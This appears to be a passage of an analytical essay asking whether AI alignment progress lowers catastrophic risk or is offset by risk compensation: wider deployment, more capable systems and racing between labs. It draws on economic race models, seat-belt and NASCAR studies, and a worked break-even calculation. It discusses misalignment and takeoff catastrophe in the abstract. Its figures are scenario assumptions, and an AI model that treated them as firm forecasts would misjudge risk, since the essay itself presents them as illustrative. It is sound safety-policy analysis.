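A lab responds to the risk it perceives, which may differ from the actual risk. If an overconfident lab believes that outsiders have done twice as much safety work as they have, it chooses C = 2S − k. With k = 1 and S = 2, survival is 0.22, compared with 0.61 for a well-informed lab. Further safety work lowers survival in both cases.

Misjudging how much extra safety work achieves has a larger effect on compensation. Suppose S = 4 and k = 1. A lab that perceives S as S² chooses C = 15, and the probability of survival is 0.02. A lab that perceives S as its square root chooses C = 1, and the probability of survival is 0.78. Trammell therefore recommends work whose benefits people underestimate, other things being equal. One commenter concluded that when people overrate a project's benefits, it is worth telling them.

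Developers may also respond to pressure from regulators, the public or their own staff. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that developers choose the safeguards that add the most safety for the least loss of usefulness only under certain conditions. A company under pressure will choose safeguards that satisfy the people applying it, and might widen a release after adopting a popular but ineffective one.

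Redwood Research also describes an opposite effect, in which a capability gain could lower m or d. A careful developer with a comfortable lead gains less from additional speed, so it can devote more resources to safety. Redwood Research expects this effect to be weaker in practice than in theory, because capability advances spread to other companies through products, hiring, conversation and hacking.

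Trammell offers advice on choosing projects, assuming that the only goal is survival. The best work makes a moderately capable system safer when a company was going to deploy it anyway, but does little to make a powerful system that the company is holding back safer to deploy. He also favors work that the company will take a long time to offset, because risk is lower in the meantime. Finally, he suggests supporting rules that limit C and tests that reveal risks developers have underestimated.

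### Competition and the performance boundary

The lab in Trammell's model has no rivals, but in a model by Robert Trager and four colleagues, several companies compete to develop a risky technology. Modeling Cooperation, a research group, built an interactive version of this model. Each company faces a safety-performance tradeoff, meaning that its level of safety limits the performance it can reach. A company that accepts more risk can build a more capable system and, if it avoids disaster, earn more.

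Suppose alignment researchers find a cheap way to make many AI systems behave well and share it with every company. A company that kept its systems' performance the same would be safer. But it can also use the discovery to build a more powerful system at its old level of risk, and it has a strong reason to do so because its rivals can too. Competition can then erase the whole safety gain.

A safety discovery still reduces risk if companies are already at a performance boundary, where any further performance would be prohibitively expensive, because they cannot use the discovery to increase performance. Trammell's model gives the same result once C reaches its limit. Oddly, this means safety research helps most when companies care least about safety, because careless companies are already at the boundary. Companies that are somewhat careful have room to take more risk, so small safety improvements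 may achieve nothing and only large ones are sure to reduce risk.

A safety technique can also move the boundary by leading researchers to new technology that raises the highest achievable performance. Even careless companies will then compensate somewhat. The model omits this effect, but its designers expect it to be smaller than when companies are far from the boundary.

They are much less worried than Trammell about an outright increase in risk. In their model, risk rises only if the safety improvement works at every level of performance and a particular mathematical rule determines who wins the competition. They call these assumptions "quite restrictive" and think the result is highly unlikely in practice.

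The disagreement comes partly from the first of these assumptions, because Trammell builds it into his survival formula. Doubling S lets his lab double C without lowering the chance of survival, however large C already is. Real alignment techniques may not work like this. Christiano, for instance, expected simple versions of RLHF to fail once systems took actions too complicated for people to judge. Developers have little reason to build more powerful systems sooner because of a technique they know will stop working on them. But if they don't know this, they are in the same position as the lab that overestimated its safeguards.

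Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, use a related model in which rival companies divide their spending between safety, which determines the probability of a disaster, and performance, which determines how competitive each company is. They calculate the companies' best strategies numerically to study the effect of changes in the price of computing power. Models in which rivals choose how fast to develop AI address race pressure more directly.

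### Seat belts and road deaths

In these models, risk compensation could be weak or overwhelming. Researchers have looked for it longest in road safety. In 1966, the first US car safety regulations required seat belts and other safety devices. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without such devices. Peltzman (1975), in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, compared death rates over time and concluded that the regulations had not reduced deaths. He found that they had saved some car occupants, but more pedestrians were killed and nonfatal accidents increased. He attributed this to drivers taking more risks because they had less to fear from a crash.

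Other researchers soon disputed the finding. Robertson (1977), in *A Critical Analysis of Peltzman's "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation"*, objected that Peltzman had combined death rates that should have been kept separate and had used unsuitable proxies. After correcting for this and separating cars from motorcycles, Robertson found that regulation had reduced deaths and had no effect on pedestrians. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the direct benefit of the safety devices was far larger.

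Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) report that most tests published by then had found some offset. But most of those tests used totals for whole states or countries, which makes it hard to separate drivers' behaviour from everything else that changed in the same years.

Seat belt laws offer a better test, because American states adopted them at different times. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that wearing belts reduced deaths, though by much less than the government's road safety agency assumed. It found no significant support for risk compensation.

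Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated this analysis with data running to 2019 instead of 1997. They compared changes in death rates between states with different laws, allowing for lasting differences between states and for nationwide trends. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths among vehicle occupants by 5 to 9 per cent. More reckless driving by belted drivers should have killed more pedestrians and cyclists, but in the main analyses the change in their death rate was indistinguishable from zero.

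A few of the additional analyses did show more deaths outside the car. When Anderson and colleagues weighted states by population, three of four versions showed an increase after states moved from a weaker law to a stronger one. The evidence against compensation is good but incomplete.

Peltzman no longer defends the strength of his original evidence. In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), he calls the study "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who submitted it today to redo it. He stands by the theory and says the remaining debate is about how large the response is in particular cases.

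Researchers may also have failed to find compensation because they stopped looking too soon. Trammell argues that drivers may take years to notice that their cars are safer and change their habits. The seat belt data give this little support. In one analysis by Anderson and colleagues, occupant deaths were about 4 per cent lower in a seat belt law's first year and 8 per cent lower after four or more years, and there was still no sign of extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. Trammell argues more convincingly that people would certainly drive more carefully if seat belts were illegal and every steering wheel had a metal spike pointing at the driver. Some compensation must therefore exist, even if the response to an ordinary safety device is too small to detect.

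### Racing drivers

*Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007) found strong evidence that drivers in NASCAR, the American stock car racing series, became more reckless as their cars became safer. Motor racing gives researchers more control because they can observe the same drivers on the same tracks in similar weather, as Sobel explains in Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007).

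NASCAR drivers drove more recklessly as safety improved, but the increase was much smaller than the safety gain. According to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015), data from 1972 to 1993 showed that a 10 per cent improvement in safety led to about 2 per cent more reckless driving. There were more accidents, but fewer injuries overall. A later study by Andrew Maness of 662 races between 1994 and 2013 found a larger response. A 10 per cent improvement raised recklessness by up to 3.8 per cent, according to the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2014). Three major safety changes together increased the number of wrecked cars by 3.6 per cent.

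A response elasticity expresses these results as the percentage rise in another parameter for each one per cent fall in the target parameter. The two studies suggest values of roughly 0.2 and 0.38 for racing. If N responded to m with an elasticity of 0.2, a 10 per cent fall in m would raise N by 2 per cent. Total risk in the illustrative model would then fall by about 6 per cent instead of 8. With an elasticity of 0.38, it would fall by about 4.5 per cent.

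Two other racing studies found worse results. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response* estimated that Formula One safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, found that a major NASCAR safety rule led to more accidents on the track and put spectators and pit crews at greater risk.

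### What carries over to AI

AI development is probably more like racing than ordinary driving. Driving dangerously may save a commuter a few minutes, but going slightly faster may win a racing driver the race. Trammell thinks this explains why compensation seems stronger in racing, where safety concerns keep drivers well below the speed they would otherwise choose. AI companies also compete for large rewards, but it is less clear whether they are holding back as much as racing drivers do.

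AI accidents can harm people who had no say in the decision, as racing accidents can harm spectators. A developer may accept a risk that looks reasonable for its shareholders while others bear most of the harm. But drivers see crashes often enough to learn how dangerous their cars are. AI developers have never seen the catastrophes in the risk model, so they respond to a safeguard based more on their beliefs about it than on experience with it. The racing elasticities are therefore a poor basis for a forecast, even if developers respond in the same direction as drivers.

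The seat belt studies also don't measure whether safer cars lead people to drive further, which is the kind of response that matters most for N. Anderson and colleagues measured deaths per mile driven, so if people drove further, total deaths could rise while that rate stayed the same or fell. We therefore can't infer much from drivers' low rate of compensation about how many more hospitals or banks will install an AI system once it becomes safer. Aircraft are a better comparison here because safety improvements helped create the mass market for flying.

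### Safeguards and wider release

Anthropic's latest models are a clear example of safeguards affecting who can use a system. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and is generally available. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

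The underlying model is the same, so a difference in capability cannot explain the difference in access. The arrangement suggests that Anthropic was willing to release the model widely only with the safeguards in place. Risk compensation requires this kind of restraint, and at least one company seems to have shown it. But Anthropic might have released the model without those safeguards if it had been unable to build them and a rival had been about to overtake it.

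In the illustrative model, much depends on how widely developers release a system. Suppose a restricted release would lead to 100 high-stakes deployments a year and a general release to 1,000, and the safeguards cut s by 95 per cent. These numbers are invented, and all other parameters keep their baseline values.

| Release | N | s | Yearly risk, R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted, without the safeguards | 100 | 0.00025 | 0.000125 |
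| General, with the safeguards | 1,000 | 0.0000125 | 0.00101 |
| General, without the safeguards | 1,000 | 0.00025 | 0.00125 |

If the company would otherwise have released the model without safeguards, the safeguards against misuse reduce risk by 19 per cent. If it would otherwise have restricted access, they make risk about eight times higher. In that case, the risk from misuse halves, but the risk from misalignment rises tenfold because the safeguards do not change m, d or h. This second comparison probably overstates the increase, since customers who could not get Fable might have used a rival's model instead. It also leaves out the benefits of wider access, which could be large.

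### How fast deployment is growing

AI deployment is growing quickly. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). Quarterly growth slowed, however, from about 144 per cent in the second quarter to about 47 per cent in the third.

Revenue is only a rough guide to N because it depends on prices as well as use, and it does not distinguish a company that drafts advertisements from one that controls a power station. Much of the use is also light. Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) that 53 per cent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily.

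Safety research also may not have caused the growth in sales. Models became much more capable over the same period and companies spent heavily on computing power, so sales would probably have soared without any new alignment work. To isolate the effect of safety, a researcher would need to compare similar systems with different safeguards, or similar customers who gained access to a safer system at different times. The seat belt researchers could make this kind of comparison because states changed their laws in different years. AI companies usually release better safeguards and better capabilities together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

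Even a small share of such growth could matter, however. A twelvefold rise equals five successive rises of about 64 per cent. Suppose that N grew as fast as Anthropic's revenue, and that alignment research halved m but also caused one of the five rises. N would then be 64 per cent higher than without the research, and total risk would be only about 2 per cent lower, instead of the 40 per cent lower it would be if N had not changed.

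## Whether alignment progress intensifies or calms the race

Race pressure is the incentive to develop or release AI faster, or with less care, because rivals might otherwise be first. In the illustrative model, it can raise d and N and reverse part of a fall in m. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would divert time and resources from safety research and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it.

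People disagree about whether alignment progress increases or reduces the pressure to race. Some argue that it makes winning look safer, so a company or government that expects to control a powerful system has more reason to want it first. Others argue that it makes waiting worthwhile, because if researchers will know more next year, a developer that waits until then can build the same system at less risk.

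*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists faith in alignment research among the beliefs that lead people to favour racing. It presents the case for racing, which it rejects, as a table of payoffs for two countries. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither raced than if both did.

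Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum account for the dangers by lowering the payoff for both countries racing from 2 to 1. Racing is still the better choice, because staying out while the rival races has a payoff of 0. If the payoff for both racing were −1, a country that expected its rival to race would do better to stay out. Alignment progress that raised this payoff from −1 to 1 would give that country a reason to race. The table leaves out timing, so it cannot represent the benefit of waiting.

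### Careful and reckless labs

A different argument for the pessimistic view concerns which labs adopt new safeguards when no regulator requires them:

1. Labs with more capable AI improve it faster than labs with less capable AI.
2. Cautious labs, which hold themselves to higher safety standards, develop AI more slowly than reckless labs.
3. Reckless labs are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without regulation, cautious labs adopt more of the safeguards that researchers recommend than reckless labs do.
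5. Safety research without regulation therefore slows the cautious labs and makes it more likely that a reckless lab takes the lead.

Under premise 1, a small delay grows into a large one, because a better model attracts investment and can help with its developer's research. But leads may shrink instead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that competitors can train their systems on a leading model's answers or steal its weights, and that catching up may be easier than advancing the frontier. If so, a cautious lab that loses a month may never fall much further behind.

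Premise 2 is true of only some safeguards. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, θ (theta) measures the conflict between safety and performance. If θ is 1, doubling a system's performance halves the safety that a given amount of computing provides. If θ is 0, performance has no effect on that safety, and if θ is negative, better performance increases it. Jensen and colleagues expect a small or negative θ where only safe products sell, as with self-driving cars. RLHF was similar, since it took little computing and gave OpenAI's customers a model they preferred. But months of testing before a release slow a lab down even if customers value the result.

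Premise 3 is almost true by definition when two labs have equally capable systems, but the danger also depends on how close the race is. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising computing for a lab that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rival often makes a disaster more likely. A large enough subsidy to any one lab makes a disaster less likely, because the others can no longer compete and the subsidised lab can concentrate on safety.

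Premise 4 fails for safeguards that benefit a lab more than they burden it, since reckless labs want those too. There is also some evidence of wider adoption for safeguards that are a net burden. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Each company agreed to internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, so a reckless signatory could still do less than a cautious one.

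The argument is therefore strongest for safeguards that take time and that customers do not notice. It also implies that some safety research would help the cautious labs. For example, if researchers made an existing safety test twice as fast, the labs that already ran it would save the most time.

### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model that most later work on AI races follows. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ (mu), and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

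Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s·e. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, where n is the number of teams, and in that case it has made its own project riskier by ε. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain, s·e/µ, equals the loss, 1/n. This gives

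s = µ/(e·n)

or s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the probability of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, it is 80 per cent. Halving the enmity among the five lowers it to 60 per cent.

If the two teams can see each other's capabilities, the probability of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a leader who sees a rival close behind takes fewer safety precautions to stay ahead.

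The model has no term for alignment progress, but a method with a low alignment tax would act like an increase in µ, because both reduce what a team gains by skimping on safety. If µ rose from 1 to 1.5, two teams would choose a safety level of 0.75, and the probability of disaster would halve to 25 per cent. A lower alignment tax therefore calms this race. But the teams choose only once and cannot wait for better methods, so the model tests only part of the optimistic view.

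### A rival that is behind

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models two states competing for a decisive military or political advantage. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and a fixed chance of moving up a level in every period. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. At the third level, a state can deploy without any risk.

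A state that is behind deploys early if it badly wants to avoid losing and its less advanced technology has a fair chance of winning. Otherwise it waits at least until it catches up. In a very hostile race, the danger can therefore fall when the state that was behind catches up, because it can then achieve the same performance with a technology it understands better.

Making the technology safer can also make the race more dangerous. In one numerical example with fairly low enmity, the weaker version of the technology causes a disaster 5 per cent of the time. If the risk from the most powerful version is above about 20 per cent, neither state ever deploys that version. If it is below about 17 per cent, both deploy the most powerful version they can at every stage. An alignment advance that cut this risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore lead both states to deploy the most powerful version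 once they could, which would raise the overall probability of disaster, although further advances would lower it.

When states are more hostile to each other, they deploy their most powerful technology even when it is riskier, so a safety improvement is less likely to change their behaviour and more likely to reduce the danger. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes withhold partial results from rival powers until the research can reduce the risk substantially. Researchers could also make a weaker version of the technology safer, to encourage states to use it instead.

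These results concern safety improvements that the states already have. Improvements they expect later have a different effect, because a state that might reach the third level, where deployment is safe, has a reason to wait.

### Waiting for safety to catch up

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to "pace the frontier", or slow AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. The heads of several rival companies soon supported him. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention.

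In the model, two firms each choose a development speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once either firm passes it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time, and the hazard λ (lambda) is the rate at which such disasters occur. A firm's profit grows at rate α (alpha) as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β (beta) as its rival's capability rises.

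If both firms race, they develop at full speed, and if both pace, they move along the threshold at speed g. When the hazard above the threshold is constant, the outcome depends on how large that hazard is. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. Between these cutoffs, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. The table uses α = 2 and β = 1.

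| Speed of safety progress, g | Hazard, λ | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Pacing |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Racing |

The first three rows support the optimistic view. When safety progress is fast, a firm that paces gives up little growth, and at g = 0.9 it still develops at 90 per cent of full speed. The last row supports the pessimistic view. If safety progress stays at 0.7 but the hazard halves, the firms can no longer sustain pacing, because they have less to fear from racing.

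Alignment research could have either effect. A technique that makes systems beyond the threshold less dangerous lowers λ, while a lasting increase in the field's rate of progress raises g. A single breakthrough might instead raise the threshold once without changing how fast it moves, and both firms could then develop at full speed without danger until they reached it.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that the threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if development is twice as fast, researchers have only half as long to use and study AI systems at each level of capability. Competition also draws people and computing away from safety work. A race could therefore lower g, which would make pacing even harder.

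Secrecy also makes pacing harder. Suppose each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival releases a new model, six months after building it. With g = 0.7, a firm that secretly raced for those six months would gain a lead equal to 1.8 months of full-speed development before its rival could respond. Between the two cutoffs, firms keep pacing only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators inside the companies, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten the delay by revealing progress before release.

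In an earlier model, firms have no safety progress to wait for. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, assume that each firm develops at full speed until it stops for good, and that the danger comes from developing the technology, not from having it. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop by the point where the percentage gain in profit from going further no longer exceeds the hazard.

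An alignment advance that lowers the hazard moves this stopping point to a higher technology level. Suppose that the hazard is constant and that a firm's profit is proportional to 1 plus its technology level, with its rival's technology held fixed. Halving the hazard from 0.5 to 0.25 then moves the stopping point from level 1 to level 3, and the probability of survival falls from 0.61 to 0.47. These figures match those for Trammell's single lab when safety work doubled. In this example, even two firms that watch each other perfectly take enough extra risk to more than cancel the safety gain.

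If the firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped, they may both race forever, which makes disaster certain. Faster detection usually helps, but it can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. This waiting can prevent an early stop when the firms only moderately trust each other to be rational.

### The value of a month

Gan estimates how much faster labs would move if they competed than if they followed a common rule. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each divide their computing between customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, they put 50 per cent into capability research and 5 per cent into safety research, and the period lasts 18 months.

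The hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs, if none has happened yet:

λ(t) = [h(F) + k(F)·dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Here F is capability, which runs from 0 to 1 over the period. h(F) is the danger of having a system at that level, and k(F)·dF/dt is the danger of moving to a new level, which grows with the speed of progress. S is the stock of safety knowledge. (The h and S here are unrelated to the h and s in the illustrative risk model.) Because S is in the exponent, each unit of knowledge cuts the remaining hazard by the same proportion. A year of safety research at the baseline rate adds 1.03 units, which multiplies the hazard at every later level by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36.

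Slowing down gives researchers more time to learn before each new level, but it also means living longer with each dangerous system. Gan's "value of a month" combines the two effects by measuring how much one more month of delay reduces cumulative hazard, the total over the whole period. At the racing speed it is 8.3 per cent, a fall of 0.083 in cumulative hazard. A month's delay by all three labs would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 per cent.

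In this model, a month of delay would have negative value if safety research produced no new knowledge, because delay would only add exposure. Neither competing labs nor a common rule would then slow development. This result is the clearest support for the view that safety progress makes waiting worthwhile.

Competing labs, however, would need a much larger cut in hazard to accept a month's delay than an industry under a common rule. The industry would accept the delay if it cut cumulative hazard by 0.25 per cent, enough to make up for receiving the profits later. A lab choosing alone counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, so its threshold is three times as high, at 0.75 per cent. The prize for commercial leadership adds another 7.5 percentage points, because a lab that delays loses ground to its rivals, which brings the total to about 8.3 per cent.

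Under a common rule on research speed, the takeoff period would last 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would be 6 per cent. If the rule could delay the end of takeoff by no more than 12 months, the probability would be 47 per cent. One lab acting alone would achieve much less. If it slowed to the rule's speed, its rivals would cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 57 per cent.

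Gan then raises the share of computing that every lab spends on safety from 5 to 25 per cent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 per cent, compared with 4.1 per cent if the labs also follow a common speed rule. The competing labs raise the share they spend on research from 50 to 75 per cent, which leaves no computing for customers. With Gan's parameters, the probability would have been about 46 per cent if they had kept research at 50 per cent. The faster race therefore cancels about a quarter of the safety gain.

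Making safety research more productive, so that each month of it yields more knowledge, has a similar effect, except when productivity starts low. The table shows the results.

| Safety knowledge gained per month, relative to baseline | Research share that racing labs choose | Probability of catastrophe | Probability if research stayed at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 95% | 89% | 86% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 75% |
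| 1.25 | 61% | 66% | 63% |
| 1.5 | 78% | 59% | 51% |
| 2 | 95% | 44% | 32% |

Each view of the race is right in part of this table. From 0.75 to 1, better safety research slows the labs, because delay then removes enough hazard to be worth falling behind. Above 1, it speeds them up, because less hazard is left and each month of delay removes less of it. The probability of catastrophe still falls in every row, though above the baseline the labs' extra speed cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the gain.

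The inputs are scenario assumptions. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of competition so that racing labs choose a 50 per cent research share. When Gan refits the model with a 25 per cent probability of catastrophe at full speed, the value of a month falls from 8.3 to 1.7 per cent. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of competition in the model leads labs to choose the assumed 50 per cent share.

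In Gan's model, the labs also earn nothing from serving customers, so they can give it up to do more research. Real companies need that income, so they might offset less of a safety gain than the model's labs do.

### An experiment with paired players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online; 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. Each participant played a company competing against one other. In every round, each company chose either safe or unsafe development. Safe development moved it forward one step, while unsafe development moved it 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one.

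The player who was further ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would choose safety more often with a 90 per cent maximum than with a 60 per cent maximum. They found almost no difference, with an effect size of −0.027 standard deviations (0.2 is usually considered small). Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

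The group with a 10 per cent maximum differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. Its regressions and theoretical model indicate more unsafe choices in this group, as risk compensation would predict, but the notes to its main chart report fewer. The researchers also added this group in a later recruitment round, so its participants may have differed in other ways.

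The most consistent pattern was that people copied their opponents. After an opponent's unsafe move, the odds of an unsafe choice were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. Someone who would otherwise choose unsafe development half the time would then choose it about 65 to 70 per cent of the time.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. In one version of the analysis, players who were behind chose unsafe development more often when both players had just chosen safety. This result was barely significant, and not significant in a similar version that left out players' first choices. In a simpler version, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. These analyses were exploratory and do not establish that being behind caused the choices.

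The experiment suggests that unsafe behaviour can spread between rivals even when neither is strongly inclined to take risks. It is weak evidence of how far companies or states would go. The participants were individuals playing for small stakes, while companies have boards, regulators and reputations to consider. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI catastrophe could harm everyone. Every participant also had a rival, so the researchers could not measure how people would have behaved without competition. Safety did not improve during the game, so nobody had a reason to wait for safer conditions.

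### Which assumptions fix the sign

The effect of alignment progress on the race depends partly on whether developers share safety knowledge. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, the threshold rises for both firms, so neither falls behind if both wait for it to rise. If one company keeps an alignment method to itself, it can go faster at the same risk, and its rivals gain nothing by waiting. But sharing can backfire. In Stafford and colleagues' example, a partial improvement available to both states ended their restraint.

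Gan shows that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the speed of the common rule. Publishing only alignment findings leaves each lab's lead intact, so the reason to race remains. Gan's calculation leaves out the delays that would come with real publication of capability findings and the help it would give foreign rivals.

Whether rivals can see each other's progress also matters, though the models seem to disagree about how. Armstrong and colleagues find that information makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh find that it helps firms pace themselves. The difference is that Armstrong's teams make one choice and cannot respond to what their rivals do next. Firms that can respond may hold back because they know a rival would see them speed up and do the same. Alignment progress is therefore more likely to calm a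 race in which developers can check on each other and respond.

The third assumption concerns whether anyone regulates the speed of development. Under Gan's common rule, making safety research 25 per cent more productive also speeds up development, but the research share rises only from 0.06 to 0.22 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe still falls from 5.8 to 4.9 per cent. The White House accord covers safety controls but leaves each company free to choose its speed.

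Without a speed rule, the result depends on how much the developers were holding back. The labs in Gan's model are already close to their limit. Putting 95 per cent of their computing into research would shorten the takeoff period only from 18 months to 14.6, so they cannot cancel most of a safety gain by speeding up. The states in Stafford and colleagues' example had been holding back their most powerful technology, and a modest safety improvement was enough to make them deploy it.

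## Calculating the net effect in a risk model

To find the net change in risk, an analyst updates every parameter the research affects and compares the new total risk with the old. The arithmetic is easy in a model as small as the illustrative one, but representing every side effect and estimating its size is harder.

### A procedure

1. Make deployment scale, capability and timing explicit parameters.
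2. List every parameter that the research could move, including any that it could improve.
3. Estimate a response elasticity for each one.
4. Multiply each change, including the change in the target, by its counterfactual share (the part that would not have happened without the research).
5. Put all the new values into the model together and recalculate total risk.
6. Report a range of results and the break-even point, where the side effects exactly cancel the benefit.

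The illustrative model already has N for deployment scale, but capability enters only through h and s. An analyst could add an index C, equal to 1 today, and let h and s rise in proportion to it. A single estimate of the capability gain would then update both. For timing, every parameter gets a value for each year t, and the expected number of catastrophes over several years is

Σ Nₜ(mₜ·dₜ·hₜ + uₜ·sₜ)

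Research that only makes something happen sooner changes the values for the years in between and leaves the later ones alone.

Direction A, the training work that halves m, also raises N by 50 per cent and h and s by 20 per cent each. Its elasticities are therefore 1 for N and 0.4 for h and s. Suppose that without this work, m would not have halved in the next two years, but N, h and s would have risen by the same amounts after six months. The counterfactual share is then 1 for the fall in m and 0.25 for the other changes, so the analyst enters the whole fall in m, a 12.5 per cent rise in N and 5 per cent rises in h and s. Total risk falls by 29 per cent. Calculating the effect period by period over the two years gives a fall of 32.5 per cent, so the share is a reasonable approximation when nobody can date each change exactly.

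The last step matters because the inputs are uncertain. Suppose an analyst thinks that halving m would raise N by between 5 and 60 per cent, and h and s by up to 20 per cent. The estimated change in risk then ranges from a 37 per cent fall to a 15 per cent rise. A central guess of 20 per cent for N and 10 per cent for h and s gives a 21 per cent fall, but reporting only that figure would hide the chance that the research increases risk.

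### The break-even condition

For small changes, the condition for a benefit follows from the percentage formula for total risk. If m falls by 1 per cent, total risk falls by 0.8 per cent. With eN, eh and es as the response elasticities of N, h and s, the side effects add eN + 0.8eh + 0.2es per cent. The research therefore lowers risk if

eN + 0.8eh + 0.2es < 0.8

If d and u also respond, their elasticities are added to the left side of the condition, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. With the capability index, the condition becomes eN + eC < 0.8. Direction A does not meet the condition, because its left side is 1 + 0.32 + 0.08 = 1.4.

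The number on the right is the FV of the target, so smaller side effects are enough to cancel the benefit of research on a less important target. For work that lowers u, the probability of a serious misuse attempt, that number is only 0.2. If N responded with an elasticity of 0.2, as recklessness did in one of the stock car studies, the response would cancel a quarter of the benefit of a small fall in m but all of the benefit of a small fall in u.

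The condition also gets stricter as alignment improves. Suppose only N responds to m, with a constant elasticity of 0.5, so that N doubles each time m falls to a quarter of its value. Risk falls until m reaches 0.0025, where the two paths contribute 0.0005 each and total risk is 20 per cent below the baseline. Any further fall in m raises total risk, because it reduces only the misalignment path, which is by then half the total, while the growth in N increases both paths. In practice N would stop growing once developers ran out of customers or computing power, and further alignment progress would then reduce risk again.

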